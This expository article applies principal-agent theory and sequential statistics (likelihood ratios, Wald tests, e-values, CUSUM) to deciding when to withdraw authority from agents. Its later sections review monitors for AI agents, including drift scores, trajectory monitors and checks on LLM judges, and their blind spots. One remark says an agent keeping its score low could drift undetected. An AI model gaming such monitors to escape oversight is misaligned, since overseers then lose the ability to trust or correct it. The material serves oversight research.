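# Withdrawing delegated authority from an agent on the evidence of its past conduct

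## Delegation, deviation and withdrawal defined

Economists call a party that lets another act on its behalf the principal, and the party that acts the agent. For example, a board of directors is the principal of its chief executive, an electorate of a politician, and a firm of the clerk who approves its invoices. The agent may also be an organisation or a piece of software. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, names two conditions that make an agent accountable: both sides understand that the agent is obliged to act for the principal, and the principal has some power, under formal or informal rules, to reward or punish the agent for how it acts. One such power is withdrawal, which means removing some or all of the agent's authority, temporarily or permanently, because of the agent's record.

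The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets a unit inside Boeing issue the certificates that declare each finished aircraft safe to fly. It withdrew this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced a limited return, with Boeing and government inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. After the two groups had comparable findings on production quality for eight months, the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. The withdrawal was partial throughout, because Boeing kept its wider authorisation to perform certification work, which the regulator renewed for three years in 2025.

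### Why principals delegate

A principal usually delegates because the agent knows more or can do the work more cheaply, but the agent's aims may differ from the principal's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is about delegation to AI systems but starts with everyday examples: people hand their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who spend less time on each case than the patient would like.

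Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which delegation is valuable only because the agent knows more. A principal must bet on which of two equally likely states of the world holds, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, so its expected gain is zero. An agent with the same aims leans towards the true state whichever it is, with 80% confidence in one case and 90% in the other. The agent therefore always picks the winning bet, and delegating the choice to it is worth 1. They also prove that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent whose values nearly match its own, while a principal that delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate a good deal of divergence. This is a reason to grant authority separately for each kind of decision, which also makes it easier to withdraw.

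In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, the principal and the agent each investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e. The principal's favourite project earns it B, while the agent's favourite earns the principal only αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent's preferences serve the principal. A principal with formal authority picks its own favourite if it knows the payoffs. If it has learned nothing, it approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a project it picked itself might be worse, and the agent then has real authority without formal authority.

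Transferring the formal right changes the choice of project only when both parties know the payoffs, because otherwise whoever is informed gets their way under either arrangement. If both parties' efforts stay fixed, delegation therefore lowers the principal's average payoff by E × e × (1 − α)B. If each side is informed half the time, B is 100 and α is 0.8, the loss is 5. But delegation also increases the agent's initiative, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. The principal's own effort falls, however, so a principal that takes authority back may by then know less about the work than if it had never delegated.

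Under this distinction, a withdrawal can also be purely formal. If a manager takes back the approval of invoices but then signs whatever the clerk puts forward, the clerk still holds the real authority.

### The invoice example

For example, a firm might let an agent decide on one invoice per round. A round is one occasion on which the agent may act and the principal may observe something. A deviation is conduct in a round that departs from what the principal asked for, whether or not anyone notices. The firm has asked for care, so carelessness is a deviation. Holding authority is worth 1 per round to the agent, in pay, standing or anything else it values, and carelessness saves it a further 0.5 in effort.

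| Agent's situation in a round | Chance that the decision is right | Payoff to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has authority, takes care | 90% | 1 |
| Has authority, is careless | 80% | 1.5 |
| Has lost authority | No decision to make | 0 |

Politicians' payoffs have the same structure in *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025). An incumbent who shirks gets the highest payoff, one who works gets somewhat less, and a politician out of office gets 0.

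The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. Authority that the agent keeps forever and uses carefully is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 2 when δ is 0.5. A patient agent, one with δ near 1, could lose far more than the 0.5 it saves in a careless round, but how well the threat of withdrawal deters the agent also depends on how much carelessness raises the chance of losing authority.

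The firm can see whether a decision turned out right but not how much care the agent took, and the outcome depends on both the agent's conduct and chance. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. Kartik and colleagues assume that an incumbent who works can produce any performance that one who shirks can, so no performance proves shirking. In the invoice example, too, a careful agent could produce any sequence of right and wrong decisions, so the firm can only compare how probable the sequence would be from a careful agent and from a careless one.

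Contract theorists use "verifiable" in a narrower sense. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, calls information "verifiable" when it is available to an external enforcer, such as a court, and "commonly observed" when all the contracting parties see it. In Watson's running example, a manager sees which of three projects a worker chose, if any, while a court sees only a yes-or-no signal whose odds vary with the choice. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, reports a dispute over how much contracts are restricted when the parties observe something a court cannot, since a well-designed procedure can often get the parties to reveal to the court what they both saw.

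The gap matters most for bonuses and damages, which a court may have to enforce. A principal can often withdraw authority without a court, by ceasing to accept the agent's decisions. For withdrawal, then, an outcome is verifiable if the principal itself can establish, at some cost and within some time, whether it met the standard. A duplicate payment is verifiable if the firm can find it in its accounts at the end of the year. The firm may never be able to establish whether a consultant's advice was worth the fee.

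### Measures that resemble withdrawal

The U.S. Code section *Issuance of certificates*, which governs the FAA's delegations, covers both withdrawal and several measures that people confuse with it. The FAA Administrator may delegate inspections and the issuing of certificates to a qualified private person, and may rescind the delegation "at any time for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate". After a rescission, somebody else decides. A separate paragraph lets the Administrator reconsider a single action of the private person, unprompted or at the request of anyone affected, and modify or reverse it. This corrects an output but leaves the delegation in place. The firm in the example does the same when it recovers a payment that the agent should have refused and lets the agent decide the next invoice as before.

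Blocking an action happens before the decision takes effect, as when Aghion and Tirole's informed principal overrules a proposal. They also describe an arrangement closer to withdrawal, "contingent delegation", in which the agent may start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later, but at a high cost, and so does so only when enough is at stake. They apply the idea to impeachment and corporate takeovers, where people lose their positions as well as the decision. Their formal version has only one project, however, so the principal judges that project alone, without a record of past conduct.

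A pay cut lowers what the agent earns but leaves it in charge. If the firm could detect carelessness, a fine of 0.5 would cancel the agent's gain from it. But a fine would not improve the work of an agent incapable of doing better, which would still get one invoice in five wrong. Some principals cannot adjust pay at all. In Kartik and colleagues' model, voters can only choose whether to retain a politician.

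Withdrawal also differs from a limit that the principal sets in advance and applies regardless of the agent's record, such as a rule that no agent may approve an invoice above a certain sum. Under the U.S. Code, for example, the FAA may not delegate findings of compliance for design features whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous until it has itself reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. The law exempts routine tasks, but not manufacturers with a clean history.

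Boeing faced another restriction in the same years, a cap on monthly production of the 737 MAX. The cap took back no delegated authority, because Boeing builds aircraft on its own account and not on the regulator's behalf. The regulator imposed it after a panel flew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and later raised it from 38 aircraft to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The cap resembled withdrawal only in that it was based on Boeing's record and changed over time.

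### Deterring agents and selecting them

Principals withdraw authority for two purposes, which the subtitle of Fearon's chapter calls selecting good types and sanctioning poor performance. Sanctions are meant for an agent that could behave either way. The agent takes care in this round because it could lose its authority in later rounds if it is careless, so the threat works before the principal carries it out. Selection concerns the agent's type, a lasting trait such as honesty or ability that the agent knows and the principal does not. The agent's reputation is the principal's current belief about that type, which the principal revises after each outcome. A principal that selects removes an agent because the record suggests that a replacement, or the principal itself, would do better from now on.

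In the invoice example, the purpose of withdrawing authority depends on the cause of the 80%. If the agent chooses each round whether to take care, the firm needs to penalise a bad record mainly because an agent that expected no penalty would stop taking care. If instead some agents can never do better than 80%, no threat will improve them, and the firm gains only by finding out which agents they are.

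Kartik and colleagues analysed the two purposes together. In each period of their model, voters keep the incumbent or draw a new politician from a pool of good types, who always work, and opportunists, who like office and dislike effort. There is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone) in which even opportunists work in every period, provided that they dislike effort only slightly, performance closely reflects effort, and politicians are patient. Under the same conditions there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. In these, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent they think is more likely than average to be good, because they expect an opportunist with that reputation to shirk more than a new one.

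Weaker incentives make it more certain that voters will end up with a good politician in the long run. When no equilibrium can keep opportunists working all the time, every equilibrium ends with a good politician permanently in office, because each opportunist eventually builds a record bad enough to be removed. Voters may have to put up with a great deal of shirking first, and the pool of candidates must always contain some good types. A regulator that oversees one large manufacturer has no such pool, and the FAA's alternative to Boeing was to do the certifying itself.

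The 2019 withdrawal of authority from Boeing is easier to understand as a judgement about what type of agent Boeing was than as a penalty for careless certifying. According to Funk, the two crashes were later blamed on a new software system that Boeing had developed. That was a design fault, but Boeing lost authority over the final check on each finished aircraft. Withdrawing that authority makes sense if the crashes were evidence about the company's standards in general.

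### Three hard cases

In the first case, a careful agent gets three of its first ten invoices wrong. A careful agent will have a record at least that bad about 7% of the time by chance alone. The agent has not deviated, so removing it would be a mistaken withdrawal, which is withdrawal from an agent that complied but whose record looked bad by chance. The firm may still have reasoned well. It cannot observe whether an agent is careful, so a rule that spared every unlucky careful agent would also spare every careless agent with the same record.

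Ambiguous instructions make deviation harder to identify. Suppose the firm tells the agent to approve "reasonable" travel costs, and the agent approves a hotel bill that the manager finds extravagant. Public bodies often work under similar mandates; Tirole cites utility regulators, who must set "just and reasonable" rates. Following the economist Herbert Simon, Tirole defines authority as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set, but here the instruction doesn't specify exactly which decisions are allowed. Conduct that falls within a fair reading of the instruction is not a deviation, even if the principal dislikes it. Punishing it deters little, since the agent could not have known what to avoid. Repeated approval of such bills may still show that the agent's judgement differs from the manager's, which is a reason to choose someone else, though rewriting the instruction will often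 be easier.

An agent can also break a rule in a way that benefits the firm. Suppose the firm forbids approving payments without a purchase order, but a supplier offers a large discount for payment the same day, and the agent approves the payment without an order and saves the firm money. This is a deviation, because the test is what the principal asked for, not how things turned out. It would not be one if the agent had been instructed to do whatever saves the firm most. Whether the firm should withdraw authority is less clear. On Herrmann and colleagues' account, an agent's better judgement can make up for a difference in aims, and the saving is some evidence of better judgement. But the firm may have adopted the rule precisely because it cannot check approvals one by one, and an agent that sets the rule aside when it sees fit has taken over a decision the firm had kept for itself. If the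 firm wants more such discounts, it would do better to permit them openly than to overlook the breach, because overlooking it would suggest to every agent that breaking the rule is acceptable as long as the result is good.

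## How much evidence shows that an agent has deviated

A principal that judges an agent on its record needs to know how strongly each outcome points to deviation. Suppose for now that the agent in the invoice example does not adjust its conduct to the test the firm applies. The firm knows that the agent decides correctly 90% of the time with care and 80% without, and it learns after each round whether the decision was right.

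### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the agent is careless, divided by its probability if the agent is careful. A careless agent decides wrongly 20% of the time and a careful one 10%, so each wrong decision doubles the ratio. Each right decision multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 0.889. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because they can then add the evidence from separate rounds. Each wrong decision adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the evidence for carelessness and each right decision subtracts 0.118, so about six right decisions cancel one wrong one.

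Suppose a careless agent gets 20% of invoices wrong and a careful one gets 10% wrong. Three errors in the first ten invoices are then about 3.5 times (2³ × 0.889⁷) as likely from a careless agent as from a careful one. The chance that an agent with this record is careless also depends on how common carelessness is. It is 78% if half of all agents are careless, but only 28% if one in ten is.

In an average round, a careless agent's record adds 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 to the evidence, while a careful agent's record subtracts 0.037. Single outcomes move the total much more, so the firm needs many rounds before the trend is clear. If careless agents were right as often as careful ones, the ratio would stay at 1 and no record would be long enough to distinguish them. The same problem arises when nobody can verify the outcomes.

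### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, turned the likelihood ratio into a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. The principal sets an upper and a lower limit and checks the ratio after each round. It withdraws authority if the ratio has reached the upper limit, clears the agent if the ratio has fallen to the lower limit, and otherwise watches another round.

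If the firm accepts a 5% chance of mistaken withdrawal and a 10% chance of clearing a careless agent, the limits are approximately ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The test then takes about 54 rounds on average with either kind of agent. A test with a fixed number of rounds would need about 100 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer rounds on average.

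*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of this test, with the same two error rates, to 23,020 admissions for coronary bypass surgery in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The test signalled when a hospital's patients had at least twice the expected odds of dying within 30 days. Over 83 hospital-years, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases at two hospitals.

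A principal that delegates indefinitely has no obvious time to clear the agent and stop watching it. It can drop the lower limit and keep only the upper one, so that the test continues unless it leads to withdrawal.

### Mistaken withdrawals and delay

With only an upper limit, the firm's one choice is how large the ratio must be before it withdraws authority. The last two columns of the table are for a careless agent. The limit on mistaken withdrawals in the second column comes from Ville's inequality, explained below.

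| Ratio at which the firm withdraws | Highest chance of ever withdrawing from a careful agent | Average rounds before a careless agent loses authority | Extra wrong decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 52 | 5 |
| 20 | 5% | 67 | 7 |
| 100 | 1% | 104 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 156 | 16 |

The third column is the logarithm of the ratio, divided by 0.044. The true averages are up to 16 rounds longer, because the last failure usually pushes the evidence past the limit. Since the delay depends on the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in mistaken withdrawals adds about 52 rounds. A firm that can hire another clerk within a week should accept a lower ratio than a regulator that oversees only one manufacturer.

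The difference between good and bad conduct usually affects the length of the test more than the limit does. If a careless agent were right 85% of the time, and the firm designed its test for that rate, the ratio would take about 380 rounds to reach 100. At 89% it would take about 8,500. Rare failures also slow the test down. If care produced 99% right decisions and carelessness 98%, each failure would still double the ratio, but failures would be so rare that the ratio would take almost 1,200 rounds to reach 100. A principal whose agent does dangerous work but rarely fails therefore can't expect to learn much from failures alone.

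### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

A firm might use an ordinary significance test instead. After some number of rounds, it calculates how often a careful agent would have a record at least this bad, and withdraws authority if the answer is below 5%. If the firm does this once, at a round it chose beforehand, at most 5% of careful agents lose their authority. If it repeats the test as the record grows, that share can exceed 5%, because each careful agent has many chances to fail.

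In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson calculated how repeatedly testing the accumulating data in a clinical trial affects the false-positive rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, ten unadjusted tests raised a 5% rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% for each test brought it back to 5%. That correction works only if the investigator knows in advance how many tests there will be.

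Without an end date, no fixed threshold works. By round 10,000 the first 100 rounds make up only 1% of the record, so the result of a test at round 10,000 barely depends on the result at round 100. The same is true of rounds 1,000,000 and 10,000. A careful agent therefore faces an endless series of almost independent tests, each with a roughly 5% chance of failure, and is certain to fail one eventually. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) gives the general result that a test with no limit on its length cannot keep a constant requirement for significance, although it can come arbitrarily close.

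Companies often use one language model to score another's output and watch for a fall in the scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried what it describes as the industry's usual method for checking the scoring model, which is to run a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window and repeat it at every new observation. The method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

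### Betting against compliance

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a family of tests that a principal can check as often as it likes. The principal bets against the claim that the agent complies. An e-value is the payout of a bet that costs 1, never pays less than zero, and pays at most 1 on average if the claim is true.

In the invoice example, suppose the bet pays 2 per unit staked if the decision is wrong and 0.889 if it is right. With a careful agent, the average payout is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the firm can't expect to gain. With a careless agent, it is 1.11. The firm starts with 1 and stakes everything on each round, so its money after any number of rounds is the product of the payouts. Since these payouts are the same factors as before, the firm's money equals the likelihood ratio.

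Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a bettor gets rich by luck. If the agent complies, the chance that the firm's money ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, and likewise for any other multiple. Suppose the firm stops betting as soon as it has 100. No choice of when to stop can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the firm's average total is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%, that outcome alone would push the average above 1. The limit covers all rounds together, however many there are, so the firm can check its total after each one.

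Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) later pointed out, in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, that Wald's test depends on the same property of the likelihood ratio, although Wald did not present it that way. In practice, a principal using Wald's test fixes its stopping rule beforehand, while one using e-values can stop, continue or change its mind for any reason. The same mathematics also describes contracts in which the agent produces the evidence. For contracts that pay the reward at the end, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* that the reward divided by the entry fee is a sequential e-value if and only if an unfit agent can never expect to profit.

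A fair bet can still be a bad one. A ticket that pays 10 for a wrong decision and nothing for a right one also pays 1 on average with a careful agent. With a careless agent it pays 2 on average, which looks better than the likelihood ratio's 1.11. But after the first right decision the firm has nothing left to stake, however often the agent fails later. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the likelihood ratio is the best bet in the sense that it makes the logarithm of the bettor's money grow fastest when the alternative is true.

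The firm doesn't need to know exactly how often either kind of agent is right. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the original bet pays only 0.94 on average, so the 1% limit protects every agent with at least a 90% chance of being right in each round. If the firm doesn't know how bad a careless agent would be, it can split its stake equally among bets designed for, say, 70%, 80% and 85%. Its total is then always at least a third of what the best of the three bets would have earned alone. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, splitting the stake takes about 25 extra rounds.

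The benchmark of 90% may be an estimate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes this problem for autonomous agents whose expected behaviour comes from a learned model. No learned model is exactly right, so an alarm only confirms that the model is inexact, which was already known. A firm that spread its bets over every rate below 90% would have the same problem, because it would eventually withdraw authority from an agent that is right 89.9% of the time. It would do better to allow a margin and bet against the claim that the agent is right at least 88% of the time. The bet designed for 80% alone allows a wider margin, because the firm's money tends to shrink with any agent that is right more than about 85.5% of the time.

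### Testing conduct in games

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies this betting method to several players who choose actions repeatedly. The monitor tests the hypothesis that the players are in some Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain on average by being the only one to change action. The monitor does not need to know which equilibrium it is. The alternative hypothesis is that at least one player could gain an average of η or more by switching to some other action, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

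The procedure has four steps:

1. The monitor opens an account containing 1 for every action of every player. It sets a threshold equal to the number of accounts divided by α, the false-alarm rate it will accept.
2. After each round, it calculates X for each account: the payoff the player received minus the payoff that the account's action would have brought, given what the others did.
3. It multiplies the account by 1 − λX, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly it bets. The account grows when the other action would have paid more.
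4. It reports a deviation as soon as any account reaches the threshold.

In equilibrium, X is at least zero on average, so each factor is an e-value. By Ville's inequality, each account's chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most α divided by the number of accounts, so the chance that any account reaches it is at most α. For two players with two actions each and an α of 5%, the threshold is 80.

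The best λ in the worst case is η, which the monitor usually doesn't know, so Gauthier and colleagues average over all values of λ. They prove that detecting a true deviation of size η then takes at most 12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)]/η² rounds on average, where b is the threshold. For a threshold of 100, this is about 2,400 rounds if η is 0.2 and about 10,400 if η is 0.1, so halving the deviation roughly quadruples the time. The bound is loose. A monitor that knew η to be 0.1 and set λ accordingly would need about 920 rounds even in the least favourable case. The invoice test is faster still because the firm knows how often each kind of agent fails, while the bound has to allow for payoffs that swing between their extremes.

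A minimum deviation size is necessary because the account grows slowly when the gain from switching is small. If switching would gain a player only 0.001 in every round, with no noise, even the boldest bet would multiply the account by only 1.001 per round, and it would take more than 4,600 rounds to reach 100.

The threshold also rises with the number of actions. Gauthier and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which limits the average share of reports that are false rather than the chance of making any false report. It can act on several moderately large accounts together, and in 300 simulated runs of a small game it never took longer than the first rule.

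Equilibrium requires an agent to act in its own interest, so an agent could fail this test by doing what the principal asked at its own expense. A principal can adapt the method by calculating X from the principal's payoffs instead of the agent's. An account then grows when another action would have served the principal better. In both versions, the monitor has to know what the payoffs from the other actions would have been. For the invoice firm, that means knowing what would have happened if the agent had refused a payment it approved, which a later section discusses.

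For games in which the situation changes from round to round, Gauthier and colleagues instead require the monitor to know the target policy, meaning the probability with which a compliant agent takes each action in each situation. The monitor can then use likelihood ratios for the actions themselves. Suppose the firm tells its agent to pick 20% of small invoices at random for a closer look, and suspects that the agent picks only 10%. Each closer look halves the likelihood ratio in favor of deviation, and each invoice without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the suspicion is correct, the ratio reaches 100 after about 125 small invoices. If the policy ruled out an action, a single instance of it would prove a deviation.

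In a simulated football game on a small grid, an attacker followed an equilibrium policy but mixed in a fraction ε of timid moves. Detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², as the theory predicts. The same pattern held in a predator-and-prey game in which the monitor did not know ε. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their two methods need either the payoffs of actions not taken or the target policy, and that nobody has yet closed the gap between them. They also assume that a deviating player deviates in the same way from the start.

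### Agents that change later

An agent that starts well and then becomes careless is much harder to catch with Wald's test, because the evidence from its careful rounds offsets the later evidence against it. After 1,000 careful rounds, the total evidence is about −37. If the agent then becomes careless, the total takes about 830 rounds to climb back to zero and another 104 to reach ln 100.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes the credit an agent builds up through careful conduct. The principal adds the evidence from each round as before, but resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. In the invoice example, the total then reaches ln 100 within about 100 rounds, on average, of the agent becoming careless, however long it was careful before.

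Under CUSUM, every careful agent eventually triggers a false alarm, because the reset also erases the good record that would have protected it. Statisticians therefore judge CUSUM by its average run length, the average number of rounds before an alarm. For a careful agent and a limit of ln 100, this is a few thousand rounds. A principal that uses CUSUM should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate before withdrawing any authority.

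A firm can also keep the lifetime limit on false alarms by dividing its first stake among bets that start in different rounds. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. If the bet that starts in round j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), an agent that turns careless after 1,000 rounds loses its authority about 415 rounds later. This delay is longer than CUSUM's but less than half that of Wald's test. Resetting also works for e-values in general, and *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) reviews methods of this kind that do not need exact failure rates.

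Hospitals can use CUSUM to monitor surgeons. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared it with a popular chart that adds up expected minus actual deaths without resetting. In one simulation, surgeons with a normal death rate of 10% lost six patients in a row, numbers 94 to 99. At patient 100, CUSUM was signalling in every case and the other chart in 32%. Both had difficulty detecting small changes. When the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients, CUSUM was signalling in only 12% of cases at patient 200, and the other chart in 7%. Steiner and Woodall had set CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and calculated that a version designed for the smaller change would have been signalling in 15% of cases.

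Their version also adjusts for each patient's risk. If the test looks for a doubling in the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64 to the evidence, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. Without this adjustment, a principal would withdraw authority from the agents it gives the hardest work.

Measured performance may also fall because of a change in the person or system that measures it. To detect this, Li proposes keeping a fixed set of items with known human ratings and having the scoring model rescore some of them at regular intervals. The items and their human ratings never change, so a shift in the model's scores for them must come from the scoring model. In all 60 runs in which Li switched the scoring model to a new version, the method identified the scoring model as the cause. When Li instead gave the scoring model stricter instructions,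 the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. The firm could do the same by mixing a few old invoices with settled answers into the pile its checker reviews.

### Drift that checks on single actions miss

Many principals check each action against fixed rules instead of keeping a statistical record. Suppose a firm requires a second signature on invoices above 10,000. An agent that used to approve two invoices a month for just under that amount begins to approve thirty a month. Every approval still satisfies the rule, so checking each one against it does not reveal the change in pattern.

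Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, studies this problem in software agents that use tools and pass tasks to other agents. A formal result in the paper states that a monitor cannot tell whether an agent still behaves as it did at the start if it sees only whether single actions broke a rule. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the rules ignore the agent's overall pattern of behaviour. The more useful part is the alternative, which records the agent's behaviour over its first 50 steps and compares later behaviour with that record. The deviation score is a weighted sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

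- The difference between the agent's current mix of tools and its original mix has a weight of 0.40. Fernandez measures it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tool in common.
- The average risk of the tools the agent used has a weight of 0.35, based on a risk rating that the principal gives each tool beforehand.
- The change in delegation depth, or how many times tasks pass from one agent to the next, has a weight of 0.25.

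To smooth out noise, each new score counts for 15% and the previous smoothed score for 85%.

In a test on a live automated workflow, the score was 0.095 after the first 50 steps. The pattern of behaviour then changed, and the score passed 0.30 nine steps later and reached 0.403 after 200 steps. The rule-based check flagged nothing. With the stated weights, the three parts of the score that Fernandez reports for the end of the run add up to only about 0.32, so some of the final 0.403 may be left over from higher scores earlier in the run.

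The absence of flags is less informative than it may seem, because Fernandez designed the drift scenarios so that the agent would break no rules. In the simulations, the forbidden tools were not among the agent's options. The experiments show that this kind of drift is possible and measurable, but not how often it happens. Fernandez concedes that the record of original behaviour is a crude summary, that the guarantee on detection time covers only gradual change, and that an agent trying to keep its score low could drift undetected. One experiment used a popular framework for AI agents, but a simple program, not a language model, chose the tools. Fernandez leaves tests with live models to future work.

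A principal who used the score to decide when to withdraw authority would face two further problems. First, the thresholds of 0.20 and 0.30 do not correspond to any known rate of false alarms, whereas a ratio of 100 does. Second, the score would rise if the agent's workload changed, even though a new mix of tools is a deviation only if the principal asked for the old one.

The fixed starting point is an advantage, however. Fernandez compared the score with a detector that measured the agent against its own recent history. In one scenario, that detector's reading peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 while the agent kept drifting, because the drifted behaviour had become part of the history.

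*SafetyDrift* (2026) tested monitors on 72 recorded runs of AI agents, 38 of which ended in a violation. Monitors that judged one or three steps at a time caught 45% to 58% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38% to 56% of the safe runs. A model that estimated where the whole run was heading caught 95% of the violations and raised false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. Part of its advantage probably came from knowing the type of task, since every run of one type ended in a violation, compared with only 3% of runs of another.

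*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compared a count of prohibited actions with a measure of how far the agent's whole mix of actions had moved from the expected mix. Both raised false alarms in at most 5% of normal episodes. The median warning before the violation was 12 steps with the count and 65 with the broader measure. The simulated agents always changed their mix of permitted actions before turning to prohibited ones, and the paper limits its claim to drift of that kind. An agent that went straight to a prohibited action would give no such warning.

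## How the threat of withdrawal deters deviation

The tests described so far take the agent's conduct as given. But an agent that knows it may lose its authority can adjust its conduct to the test, and a test that rarely removes careful agents may give it little reason to be careful. For example, a firm that withdraws authority at a likelihood ratio of 100 takes about 104 rounds to catch a careless agent. An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.95 values a round that far away at only 0.5% of the present one, so the prospect of losing authority hardly matters to it.

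### The deterrence condition

Suppose that each round with authority is worth v to an agent that complies, and that a deviation brings it a further g in that round. The firm withdraws authority permanently with probability f after a round of compliance and with probability q after a deviation. Let V be the value today of holding authority and always complying. The agent receives v now and still has its authority in the next round with probability 1 − f, so V = v + δ(1 − f)V. Solving for V gives:

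V = v/(1 − δ(1 − f))

If the agent deviates once and complies from then on, it gains g now, but its chance of losing authority rises from f to q. What it stands to lose is V, which starts in the next round and is therefore worth δV today. The agent complies when:

g ≤ δ(q − f)V

The right-hand side measures the strength of the threat. It is enough to check that a single careless round doesn't benefit the agent. An agent that keeps its authority faces the same choice in the next round, so a longer run of careless rounds wouldn't benefit it either.

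Game theorists call a rule like this a trigger strategy, meaning that a specified event ends cooperation, in this case permanently. If the firm noticed every deviation and never withdrew authority by mistake, f would be 0 and q would be 1. In the invoice example, where v is 1 and g is 0.5, the threat would then deter any agent with δ of at least 1/3. But the firm sees only whether decisions turn out right. If it withdraws authority after any wrong decision, f is 0.1 and q is 0.2, and the threat deters only agents with δ of at least 0.91.

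At δ = 0.95, V is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or 6.9, and the strength of the threat is 0.95 × 0.1 × 6.9, or 0.66. This exceeds the 0.5 that the agent saves through carelessness, so the rule deters it. The price is that a careful agent keeps its authority for only ten rounds on average. The firm could be more lenient by drawing lots after each wrong decision and withdrawing authority only some of the time:

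| Share of wrong decisions that lead to withdrawal | Value of authority to a careful agent | Strength of the threat | Does it deter carelessness? | Average rounds before a careful agent loses authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.9 | 0.66 | Yes | 10 |
| 53% | 10.0 | 0.50 | Just | 19 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 0.49 | No | 20 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 0.16 | No | 100 |

Making the rule more lenient by halving the chance of withdrawal weakens the threat by only a quarter, because a careful agent then expects to keep its authority for longer and has more to lose. For the same reason, a rule that often removes careful agents loses some of its deterrent effect, since an agent that expects to lose its authority soon anyway has little reason to protect it.

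The firm can also strengthen the threat by making authority more valuable. If it raised v from 1 to 1.03, withdrawing authority after half of all wrong decisions would be enough, and a careful agent would last twice as long as under the strictest rule. When a firm does this by paying more than the agent could earn elsewhere, economists call the pay an efficiency wage. Because v is the agent's gain over its next best option, a clerk who could immediately get an identical job would lose nothing by being dismissed, and the threat would not work at any δ.

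### Why patience does not remove the cost

A very patient agent can be deterred by a mild threat, so the firm can make mistaken withdrawals rare. At δ = 0.999, withdrawing authority after 1% of wrong decisions is enough, and a careful agent keeps its authority for about 1,000 rounds on average. Even so, the risk of mistaken withdrawal reduces the value of its authority from 1,000 to 500. At δ = 0.95, with the most lenient rule that still deters, the risk reduces the value from 20 to 10. The risk halves the value in both cases because a more patient agent can be deterred by a smaller risk but also cares more about the future rounds it could lose.

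The size of the loss depends on the likelihood ratio L = q/f, which is 2 in the example. When the threat is just strong enough to deter carelessness, the expected loss from mistaken withdrawal is g/(L − 1) per round, whatever the value of δ. Here that is 0.5, or half the value of authority. If a careful agent made the right decision 99% of the time and a careless one 90%, L would be 10 and the loss only 0.06. If the figures were 90% and 85%, L would be 1.5 and the loss would equal the entire value of authority, so no rule based on single wrong decisions could deter carelessness, however patient the agent was. The firm shares this loss if it has to do the work itself or train somebody new.

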